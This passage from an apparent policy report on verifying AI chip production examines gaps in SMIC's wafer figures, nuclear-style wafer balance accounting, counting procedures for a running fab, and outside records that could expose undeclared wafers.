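| Sales | 9.70 million |

Implied output exceeds sales by about 1.35 million wafers. Wafers added to stock account for 0.43 million of that, or roughly a third. The other 0.92 million, about 8% of implied output, is the difference between implied output and the production that SMIC reported, so additions to stock can't explain it.

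The annual table doesn't show how much stock SMIC added in each quarter, but the company's accounts allow a rough estimate. In the third quarter of 2024, SMIC's inventories rose by $137 million, and its cost of sales was about $814 per wafer sold. If the whole increase had been finished wafers at that cost, SMIC would have added about 168,000 wafers, compared with a gap of 276,000 that quarter. The true number was probably lower, because inventories normally also include raw materials and unfinished wafers.

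Stock can also reduce the gap when a company sells more than it makes. That may be why the gap was only 1% in the second quarter of 2024, though SMIC's quarterly results don't include the production figure needed to check. The timing also depends partly on customers, whose "timely wafer acceptance" SMIC lists among the uncertainties that could affect its results.

By the end of 2025, SMIC's stock of wafers equaled about two months of sales. In 2024 it also made about 440,000 more wafers than it sold, based on the growth rates in the same table. Its stock therefore more than doubled in two years.

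### The explanations that remain guesses

Something else must account for the 8% of implied output missing from SMIC's production figure. At least three explanations are possible, and the footnotes don't show which is right.

SMIC may count development wafers in the "total wafer output" that it uses for utilization but leave them out of the production table. According to its annual report, a new product goes through a small trial batch, then "risk production" while engineers improve the process, and then mass production. Wafers in the first two stages use the same machines as the rest. Development wafers would explain the whole difference if the table omitted about one wafer in 12 for this reason. That is plausible, since engineering lots can make up as much as a third of the lots in progress at a fab, by the earlier estimate. But customers may pay for some trial wafers, which SMIC would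 then presumably count as sales.

The company may also weight wafers by complexity in one figure but not in the other. Suppose a fab makes 1,000 wafers, and 200 of them need 40% more work than a standard wafer. Its weighted output is 800 + (200 × 1.4) = 1,080, but it has only 1,000 wafers to sell. That alone would produce a gap of about 7%. A shift toward more complex chips would widen the gap, as happened between 2024 and 2025. This explanation fits the phrase "standard logic" fairly well. But if SMIC used the same weights for output, production and sales, the weighting would not create a gap.

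The third candidate is the estimated capacity. If it averaged about 900,000 wafers a month in 2025 instead of 985,000, that alone would make the implied output match the reported production. SMIC might set the estimate below its published capacity to allow for the products it expects to make. The remark about new capacity in 2022 suggests that SMIC includes new machines in the estimate fairly soon, but doesn't show how much capacity it assigns them.

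An inspector could decide between these explanations by asking SMIC for the estimated capacity and total output behind one quarter's utilization rate. If the output matched the production table, the estimated capacity would be the cause. If the output was higher than in the table, the inspector could ask for a list of the extra wafers. If the extra "wafers" came from weighting, SMIC couldn't list them, but it should be able to provide the weights.

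### Hua Hong and utilization of 103%

Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, seems to have had a similar gap in the second quarter of 2021, so SMIC may not be unusual. Hua Hong's capacity and utilization implied an output of about 880,000 8-inch equivalent wafers, but it shipped about 730,000, or 17% fewer. These figures are secondhand, so an inspector should check them against Hua Hong's own results before relying on them. Without Hua Hong's footnotes, there is no good reason to assume that the gap had the same causes as SMIC's.

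More recent figures show that ranking companies by utilization can be misleading. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports that utilization in the second quarter of 2026 approached 94% at SMIC and 103% at Hua Hong. It compares these figures with TrendForce's average of 88% for the world's ten largest foundries in the first half of the year.

That average covers only 8-inch wafers, while SMIC's rate covers its whole business. 12-inch wafers brought in 77% of SMIC's wafer revenue in 2025. The average also covers six months, while the companies' figures cover three. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that SMIC's fabs were busier than most, though they may well have been.

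Hua Hong's machines were not necessarily busier than SMIC's either, because the two companies may allow for maintenance differently. Suppose two identical fabs each run their machines for 670 of the 720 hours in a month and make the same number of wafers. One defines full capacity as all 720 hours and reports 93% utilization. The other subtracts 70 hours for planned maintenance, which leaves a full capacity of 650 hours. It finishes the maintenance in 50 hours and reports 103%.

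Comparing a company's figures with its own earlier ones is safer, as long as its definitions stay the same, but the figures can swing widely for ordinary business reasons. SMIC's shipments fell by 17% in 2023, from 7.1 million wafers to 5.9 million, and then rose by 37% in 2024. Its utilization was 92.1% in the third quarter of 2022 and 77.1% a year later. If an agreement had used 2023 as the baseline for SMIC, the company's ordinary recovery in 2024 would have looked like a large expansion.

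## Reconciling the counts in an inspection

SMIC's published figures leave a gap of hundreds of thousands of wafers that an outsider can only guess about. An inspector inside a fab can ask for the numbers behind each total and check that they add up. The basic check is a balance, much like the one on a bank statement:

opening WIP + starts + transfers in − outs − scrap − transfers out = closing WIP

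The left side is the number of wafers that should be in progress at the end of the period, according to the records. The right side should come from a physical count. If they differ, either a record is wrong or some wafers aren't where they should be.

Nuclear inspectors use the same sum. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* defines that term as the opening physical inventory, plus increases, minus decreases, minus the closing physical inventory. For material in separate, countable items, the result should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. Wafers are countable, so the target for a fab is also zero.

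The balance works only if every term uses the same counting events and covers the same classes of wafer. Otherwise, wafers can seem to be missing even when the fab has reported honestly.

### A quarter in which 2,300 wafers seem to vanish

Take an invented fab that begins a quarter with 62,000 wafers in progress. It starts 90,000 product wafers and 3,000 engineering wafers. It finishes 87,000 product wafers, uses up 2,800 engineering wafers in experiments, and scraps 1,500 wafers. It sends nothing to other sites partway through and receives nothing from them:

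62,000 + 90,000 + 3,000 − 87,000 − 2,800 − 1,500 = 63,700

An inspector counts the wafers in progress and finds 63,700, so none are missing.

Suppose, however, that the fab's declaration lists only product starts, shipments and scrap. It shipped 84,500 wafers, so the declaration implies a different closing WIP:

62,000 + 90,000 − 84,500 − 1,500 = 66,000

The inspector still finds 63,700. The fab now appears to have lost 2,300 wafers, enough for about 138,000 large dies before yield loss. The whole difference comes from the definitions:

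| What the declaration does | Effect on the expected WIP |
|---|---|
| Treats 2,500 finished but unshipped wafers as still in progress | 2,500 too high |
| Leaves out 3,000 engineering starts | 3,000 too low |
| Leaves out 2,800 engineering wafers used up | 2,800 too high |
| Total | 2,300 too high |

The fab diverted no wafers. It finished 2,500 wafers that it hadn't yet shipped, and it added a net 200 engineering wafers that the declaration didn't include.

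Mistakes like these can also cancel out. If the fab had shipped 86,800 wafers, only 200 would have been waiting for shipment, and the same faulty declaration would have implied 63,700 wafers, matching the physical count even though it used the wrong event for outs and omitted a class of wafer.

### Checking the explanation

The inspector should not accept the 2,500 unshipped wafers just because they make the sum work. They should be in the stockroom, where someone can count them. If the stockroom held 4,000 finished wafers at the start of the quarter, it should now hold 6,500:

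4,000 + 87,000 − 84,500 = 6,500

Suppose the inspector finds only 6,200 wafers in the stockroom, 300 too few. The production floor's balance still closes, because those 300 wafers finished processing before they went missing. Only the stockroom's own balance shows the shortfall. The missing wafers could carry 18,000 large dies before yield loss.

The *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, describes accounting at three levels: the material balance area, the facility and the state. A material balance area is a zone with its own set of accounts. By analogy with nuclear practice, a fab could have three such areas, for blank wafers, wafers in progress and finished stock. A wafer leaving one area would have to appear in the next, so a discrepancy would show roughly where the wafer disappeared. A fab that keeps banked wafers in a separate warehouse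 might need a fourth area.

### Counting a fab that is still running

A fab can't reasonably stop for a stock count. At an average of 23 wafers per FOUP, the 63,700 wafers in the example would fill about 2,800 FOUPs, many of them on their way to a machine or partly unloaded into one. One plausible procedure, assembled from the records that fabs already keep, would go like this:

1. Inspectors watch the exits, then choose a cutoff time without telling the fab in advance.
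2. They take a copy of the MES records as they stand at that time.
3. Over the next day or two, they collect the measured slot maps from the machines. At around eight moves a day, most FOUPs in normal production should reach at least one machine in that time.
4. They go and open the FOUPs that haven't moved, which will mostly hold banked wafers and lots on hold.
5. They use the wafer IDs to remove anything they counted twice, and add back wafers that finished or broke after the cutoff.
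6. They read the codes on a random sample of wafers and compare them with the MES.

The last step is meant to catch substitutions. If the fab took 300 product wafers and put blanks in their slots, every slot map would still be correct. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 300 blanks out of 63,700 wafers, the inspectors would need to sample about 630. If the fab had replaced 3,000, a sample of about 62 would be enough. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise notes that random sampling finds violations quickly when there are many forbidden items and not vastly more permitted ones. A few hundred blanks in a large fab are harder to find because they are a small share of the total.

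The inspectors should also sample in the other direction, by picking wafers from the floor and looking for them in the MES. If a fab starts and ships wafers without recording them, the balance will still close, but those wafers will be on the floor while they are being processed. The fab in the example finishes or loses about 1,000 wafers a day, so each wafer spends about 63 days on the floor. If it also starts ten undeclared wafers a day, an unannounced physical count should find about 630 more wafers than the MES shows.

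The fab could hide those 630 wafers in 26 FOUPs and move them to another building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each data center with AI chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If the same standard applied to fabs, there would be plenty of time to move 26 boxes, so the procedure starts with the exits. Baker's outline of possible measures for advanced fabs includes permanent monitoring of the gates, focused on AI chips, chipmaking machines and construction materials. A fab ships wafers, so an agreement would have to add wafers to that list.

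The first count needs the most care because there is no earlier count to check it against. In every later quarter, the opening WIP is the previous quarter's closing WIP. A fab that hid 1,000 part-finished wafers from the first count could finish and ship them over the following months, and every balance would still close.

### What a declaration has to define first

Under the same draft treaty, countries would submit their first register of AI chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry in which fabs would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. Neither record would be enough for a wafer balance, which also needs WIP, scrap and transfers.

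Before the first count, the parties would have to settle at least the following points. The list is inferred from how fabs' definitions differ, and no existing agreement seems to contain a similar list.

1. **Boundary:** which buildings, stockrooms and outside warehouses the account covers.
2. **Starts and outs:** one event for each, named by its step and its position in the route.
3. **Cutoff:** the exact time and time zone, and how to treat wafers that are inside a machine at that moment.
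4. **Classes:** separate balances for product, engineering, non-product, carrier and interposer wafers. When the fab moves a wafer from one class to another, it should leave one balance and enter the other on the same date.
5. **Scrap:** whether a wafer leaves the account when staff record it as scrap or when an inspector sees it destroyed. The draft treaty's rule for defective chips points to the second. The 1,500 scrapped wafers in the example would then stay in the account, on a line of their own, until an inspector had watched their destruction.
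6. **Transfers:** who counts a wafer on a truck. If a company sends 500 wafers a day between two sites and the trip takes two days, 1,000 wafers are always at neither site. The simplest rule is that they belong to the sender until the receiver signs for them.
7. **Bonding:** an extra term for wafers that become part of a stack.
8. **Storage and reuse:** separate lines for banked wafers, lots on long holds and reclaimed wafers.
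9. **Units:** physical wafers of each diameter, not lots, 300mm equivalents or weighted counts.
10. **Corrections:** how long the fab may revise an old figure, and a requirement to keep the original one.
11. **Conflicts:** which record prevails if the MES, a machine log and a physical count disagree. It should normally be the physical count.
12. **Tolerance:** how large a difference triggers an investigation.

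The last item may be the hardest to negotiate. Fabs will want some allowance for clerical errors, but even 1% of the closing WIP in the example is 637 wafers, nearly four times the 167 that could carry 10,000 H100-size dies. A better rule might allow no permanent difference but give the fab a fixed time to find each missing wafer or explain what happened to it. This is practical if the parties work from lists of wafer IDs, because they can then see which wafers are missing.

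### Which counts an outsider can check

A count is most useful to an inspector if someone outside the fab keeps a record of the same thing and has no reason to help the fab lie. The following ranking applies this criterion to the units in a fab's records. The order is a judgment, and a different agreement might justify a different one. A "test house" here is any company that tests or packages chips after the wafers leave the fab.

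| Unit | Record to compare it with | Likely error | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wafer IDs | The silicon supplier's delivery lists and the test house's receipts | Copied marks, or codes that a machine took from the MES without reading the wafer | Silicon purchases and, with lot records, output for each customer |
| 2. Slot maps | Sensor readings in the machine logs, or the inspector's own look inside the box | The expected map in place of the measured one | Very little |
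| 3. Lots | The customer's orders and the test house's receipts | Child lots counted as new starts | Customers, order sizes and experiments |
| 4. Starts and outs | Deliveries of blanks at one end, shipping papers and test-house receipts at the other | Different counting events | Production volume and line yield |
| 5. Carriers | The FOUP maker's invoices | Boxes that are only partly full | Almost nothing |
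| 6. Moves | Machine logs | Different definitions of a step | Length of routes, speed and bottlenecks |
| 7. Capacity equivalents | Machine purchases and floor space | Wrong assumptions about layers or wafer sizes | Expansion plans and machine performance |

Wafer IDs come first because they let inspectors compare lists of wafers instead of just totals. If 300 wafers are missing and the fab has added 300 others, the totals match but 600 IDs don't. But somebody could copy an ID. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers on chips would not hold up against a determined adversary, and the same surely applies to laser-marked dots on wafers.

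Slot maps are less independent than their place in the table suggests, because the machines that produce them belong to the fab and, under SEMI's tracking standard, send their readings to the fab's own software. The inspector needs a copy of the readings made before anyone could edit them. Slot maps still rank above lots, which no sensor can detect, although more than one company's database records lots.

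An agreement would probably limit starts and outs, yet they rank only fourth. The fab calculates them from the records ranked above them, so an inspector can check them only as well as those records. Moves and capacity depend even more on the fab's definitions, though an investment in lithography machines or floor space is hard to hide.

The US government made a similar choice between measures in 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the export rules for advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The bureau had found that foundries often couldn't verify their customers' claims about how powerful a chip was. Some contracts forbade the foundry to analyze the design file, and the file wouldn't necessarily have settled the question. The bureau therefore based its controls on the process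 generation, which a foundry always knows, and the number of transistors, which it can verify with the company that packages the chip.

### Keeping commercial secrets

Secrecy is a serious obstacle, because a full set of MES records would show a competitor how the fab works. A wafer balance needs much less information, and doesn't require chip designs, machine settings or the share of dies that work. Chipmakers guard that share closely, and an agreement that capped the number of chips would require it, so they would find a cap on wafers easier to accept.

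The inspectors have to know which wafers carry AI processors. They could get a first indication without seeing a design, because the dies are visible on the front of a patterned wafer and can be measured from a photograph. Large dies made on an advanced process deserve attention, but small ones aren't necessarily harmless. The bureau describes how a customer could order a chip just below the threshold for scrutiny and have another company build it into a package that exceeds the limits. The inspectors would therefore also need to learn from the test house what became of the wafers.

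Suppliers and test houses could send their lists straight to the inspectors, who would compare them with the fab's list and tell the parties only about mismatches. Neither the fab nor its test house would see the other's business with anyone else. But the inspectors would see both, so an agreement would need strict rules on who could be an inspector and where inspectors could work afterwards.

### What false records would still have to match

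Suppose the fab makes 1,000 undeclared AI wafers in a quarter and removes every trace of them from its MES, leaving consistent records of lots, moves, scrap and WIP. The wafers could carry 60,000 large dies, and if half of those work, the fab has 30,000 processors to hide. Several companies outside the fab may have records that contradict the MES.

The first is the silicon supplier, which delivered 1,000 blanks that the fab didn't declare as starts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the materials that governments could restrict, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* questions whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. That doubt is reasonable for silicon in general, since AI processors and phone chips can be made from the same blanks. It matters less at a known fab, where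 the inspector only has to account for the blanks that arrived. The fab's best excuse would be that it used the 1,000 blanks as test wafers. If so, it should be able to show the inspector many of them, along with the broken pieces of the rest.

Mask makers would be less help, because the fab could use its existing masks if the undeclared wafers carried a chip it also makes openly. An undeclared design would need its own set, perhaps 80 masks for an 80-layer chip, and whoever made them would know. Electricity use would not help either, because 1,000 wafers are only about 1% of this fab's quarterly starts.

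The inspector next checks the records of the companies that move, test and package the wafers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring the training of large AI models, would require secure and verifiable transport of the wafers, and later the dies, at every step, because the plants that process finished wafers are less concentrated than the fabs. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the same rule for finished chips. The rule gives a test house a strong reason to count the wafers before signing for them, which makes its receipts valuable to an inspector.

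That only helps if the test house is independent, and TSMC both makes and packages many AI processors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing facilities. The proposal is for small security processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, but it would be a partial remedy here too, because a fab that couldn't choose its test house would find it harder to arrange a false receipt. For AI processors this would be expensive, because each test house would need equipment and software for every product. More companies would also learn about the chips.

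Memory may be the best check. If each of the 30,000 processors used five stacks of HBM, as the H100 does, making them would require 150,000 stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten list three HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a government trying to cheat would probably need help from a company outside its control. This check would fail if the government could get HBM from a factory of its own.

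Finally, someone has to install the processors, and an inspector could trace a chip in a data center back to a wafer that the fab's records don't contain. But a census of the world's AI chips is much too rough to reveal 1,000 missing wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organization Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. At 30 working dies per wafer and one die per chip, a million chips would come from about 33,000 wafers.

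How reliable these checks are depends on who is cheating. A company acting alone would have to deceive or bribe its suppliers, shipping firm and test house. A government could order all of them to falsify their records if they were all on its territory. At least one outside record should therefore come from a company in another country.

### Audits that already exist

Several kinds of auditor already have reasons to check parts of this account. A customer wants to know whether it received the wafers it paid for. A financial auditor checks whether the inventory a company reports exists and is worth what the company claims, and may attend a stock count. But financial auditors concentrate on errors large enough to mislead investors. At TSMC's average revenue of about $8,100 per wafer, 1,000 wafers bring in roughly $8 million, while TSMC takes in about $30 billion a quarter. Even if AI wafers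 sell for several times the average, 1,000 of them would account for a tiny share of that revenue.

Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for unusual movements of critical hardware and raw materials. They cite Blue Lantern, a US program that checks the buyers of exported weapons before the government grants a license, before shipment and after delivery. Customs records could confirm that a box of wafers left the country, but would not show wafers sent to a domestic test house.

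Chemical plant inspections may be the closest model for the visit itself. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons first tour a plant, then draw up a detailed plan, inspect the site and review its records. They spend more time on plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. Fab inspections could follow the same pattern, with the most frequent visits to fabs that make large dies on advanced processes. But a tour before the count would be a mistake if it gave the fab time to move wafers.

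The 2025 US foundry due diligence rule, which relies on process generation and transistor count, is the most relevant precedent because it requires reports from the fabs themselves. It treats an advanced logic chip as subject to the strictest export controls unless a trusted party vouches for it. That party can be a chip designer approved by the US government, or one that meets certain conditions and is "authorized" in the meantime. An approved packaging company can also attest to the number of transistors in the finished product.

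Fabs must report every quarter on the controlled chips they sell to authorized designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Special Reporting and Notification* requires each report to include the designer's name and contact details, the product names, the quantity of chips sold, and the form the fab used to vet the customer. One question on the form is whether the quantity ordered is inconsistent with the size of the customer's business.

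As a source for a wafer balance, the report has large gaps:

- It doesn't include starts, WIP, scrap or any count of wafers. A sale of 500,000 single-die chips could represent about 8,300 wafers if all 60 dies on each one worked, or 16,700 if half did.
- It leaves out sales to approved designers. The original list of these included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Alphabet, so the report probably misses most of the world's AI chips.
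- Its quarters end in January, April, July and October, so nobody can compare them directly with the calendar quarters in TSMC's results.

The report will also cover fewer companies as more designers are approved. Designers originally had to apply by April 13, 2026 to keep their authorized status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. From then on, a designer stays authorized for only 180 days after applying. The bureau expects the extension to add 20 approved designers, and fabs won't have to include sales to those designers in the report.

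These gaps make sense because the rule is meant to show the US government who is buying advanced chips, and the government generally trusts the fabs to know how many they made. An inspector under an international agreement couldn't assume that. The rule also relies heavily on companies' own statements. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, notes that fabs have to collect the information and verify what designers and packaging companies tell them. It also expresses doubt that the bureau has the capacity to enforce this rule and a related one on chip exports.

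CSIS also describes the case that exposed the problem, in which chips made by TSMC reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US export restrictions. CSIS cites it as an example of how Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary designers to get around the rules. If TSMC recorded those wafers as it would any other order, its wafer balance would have closed to zero in every quarter, because the false information was about the customer.
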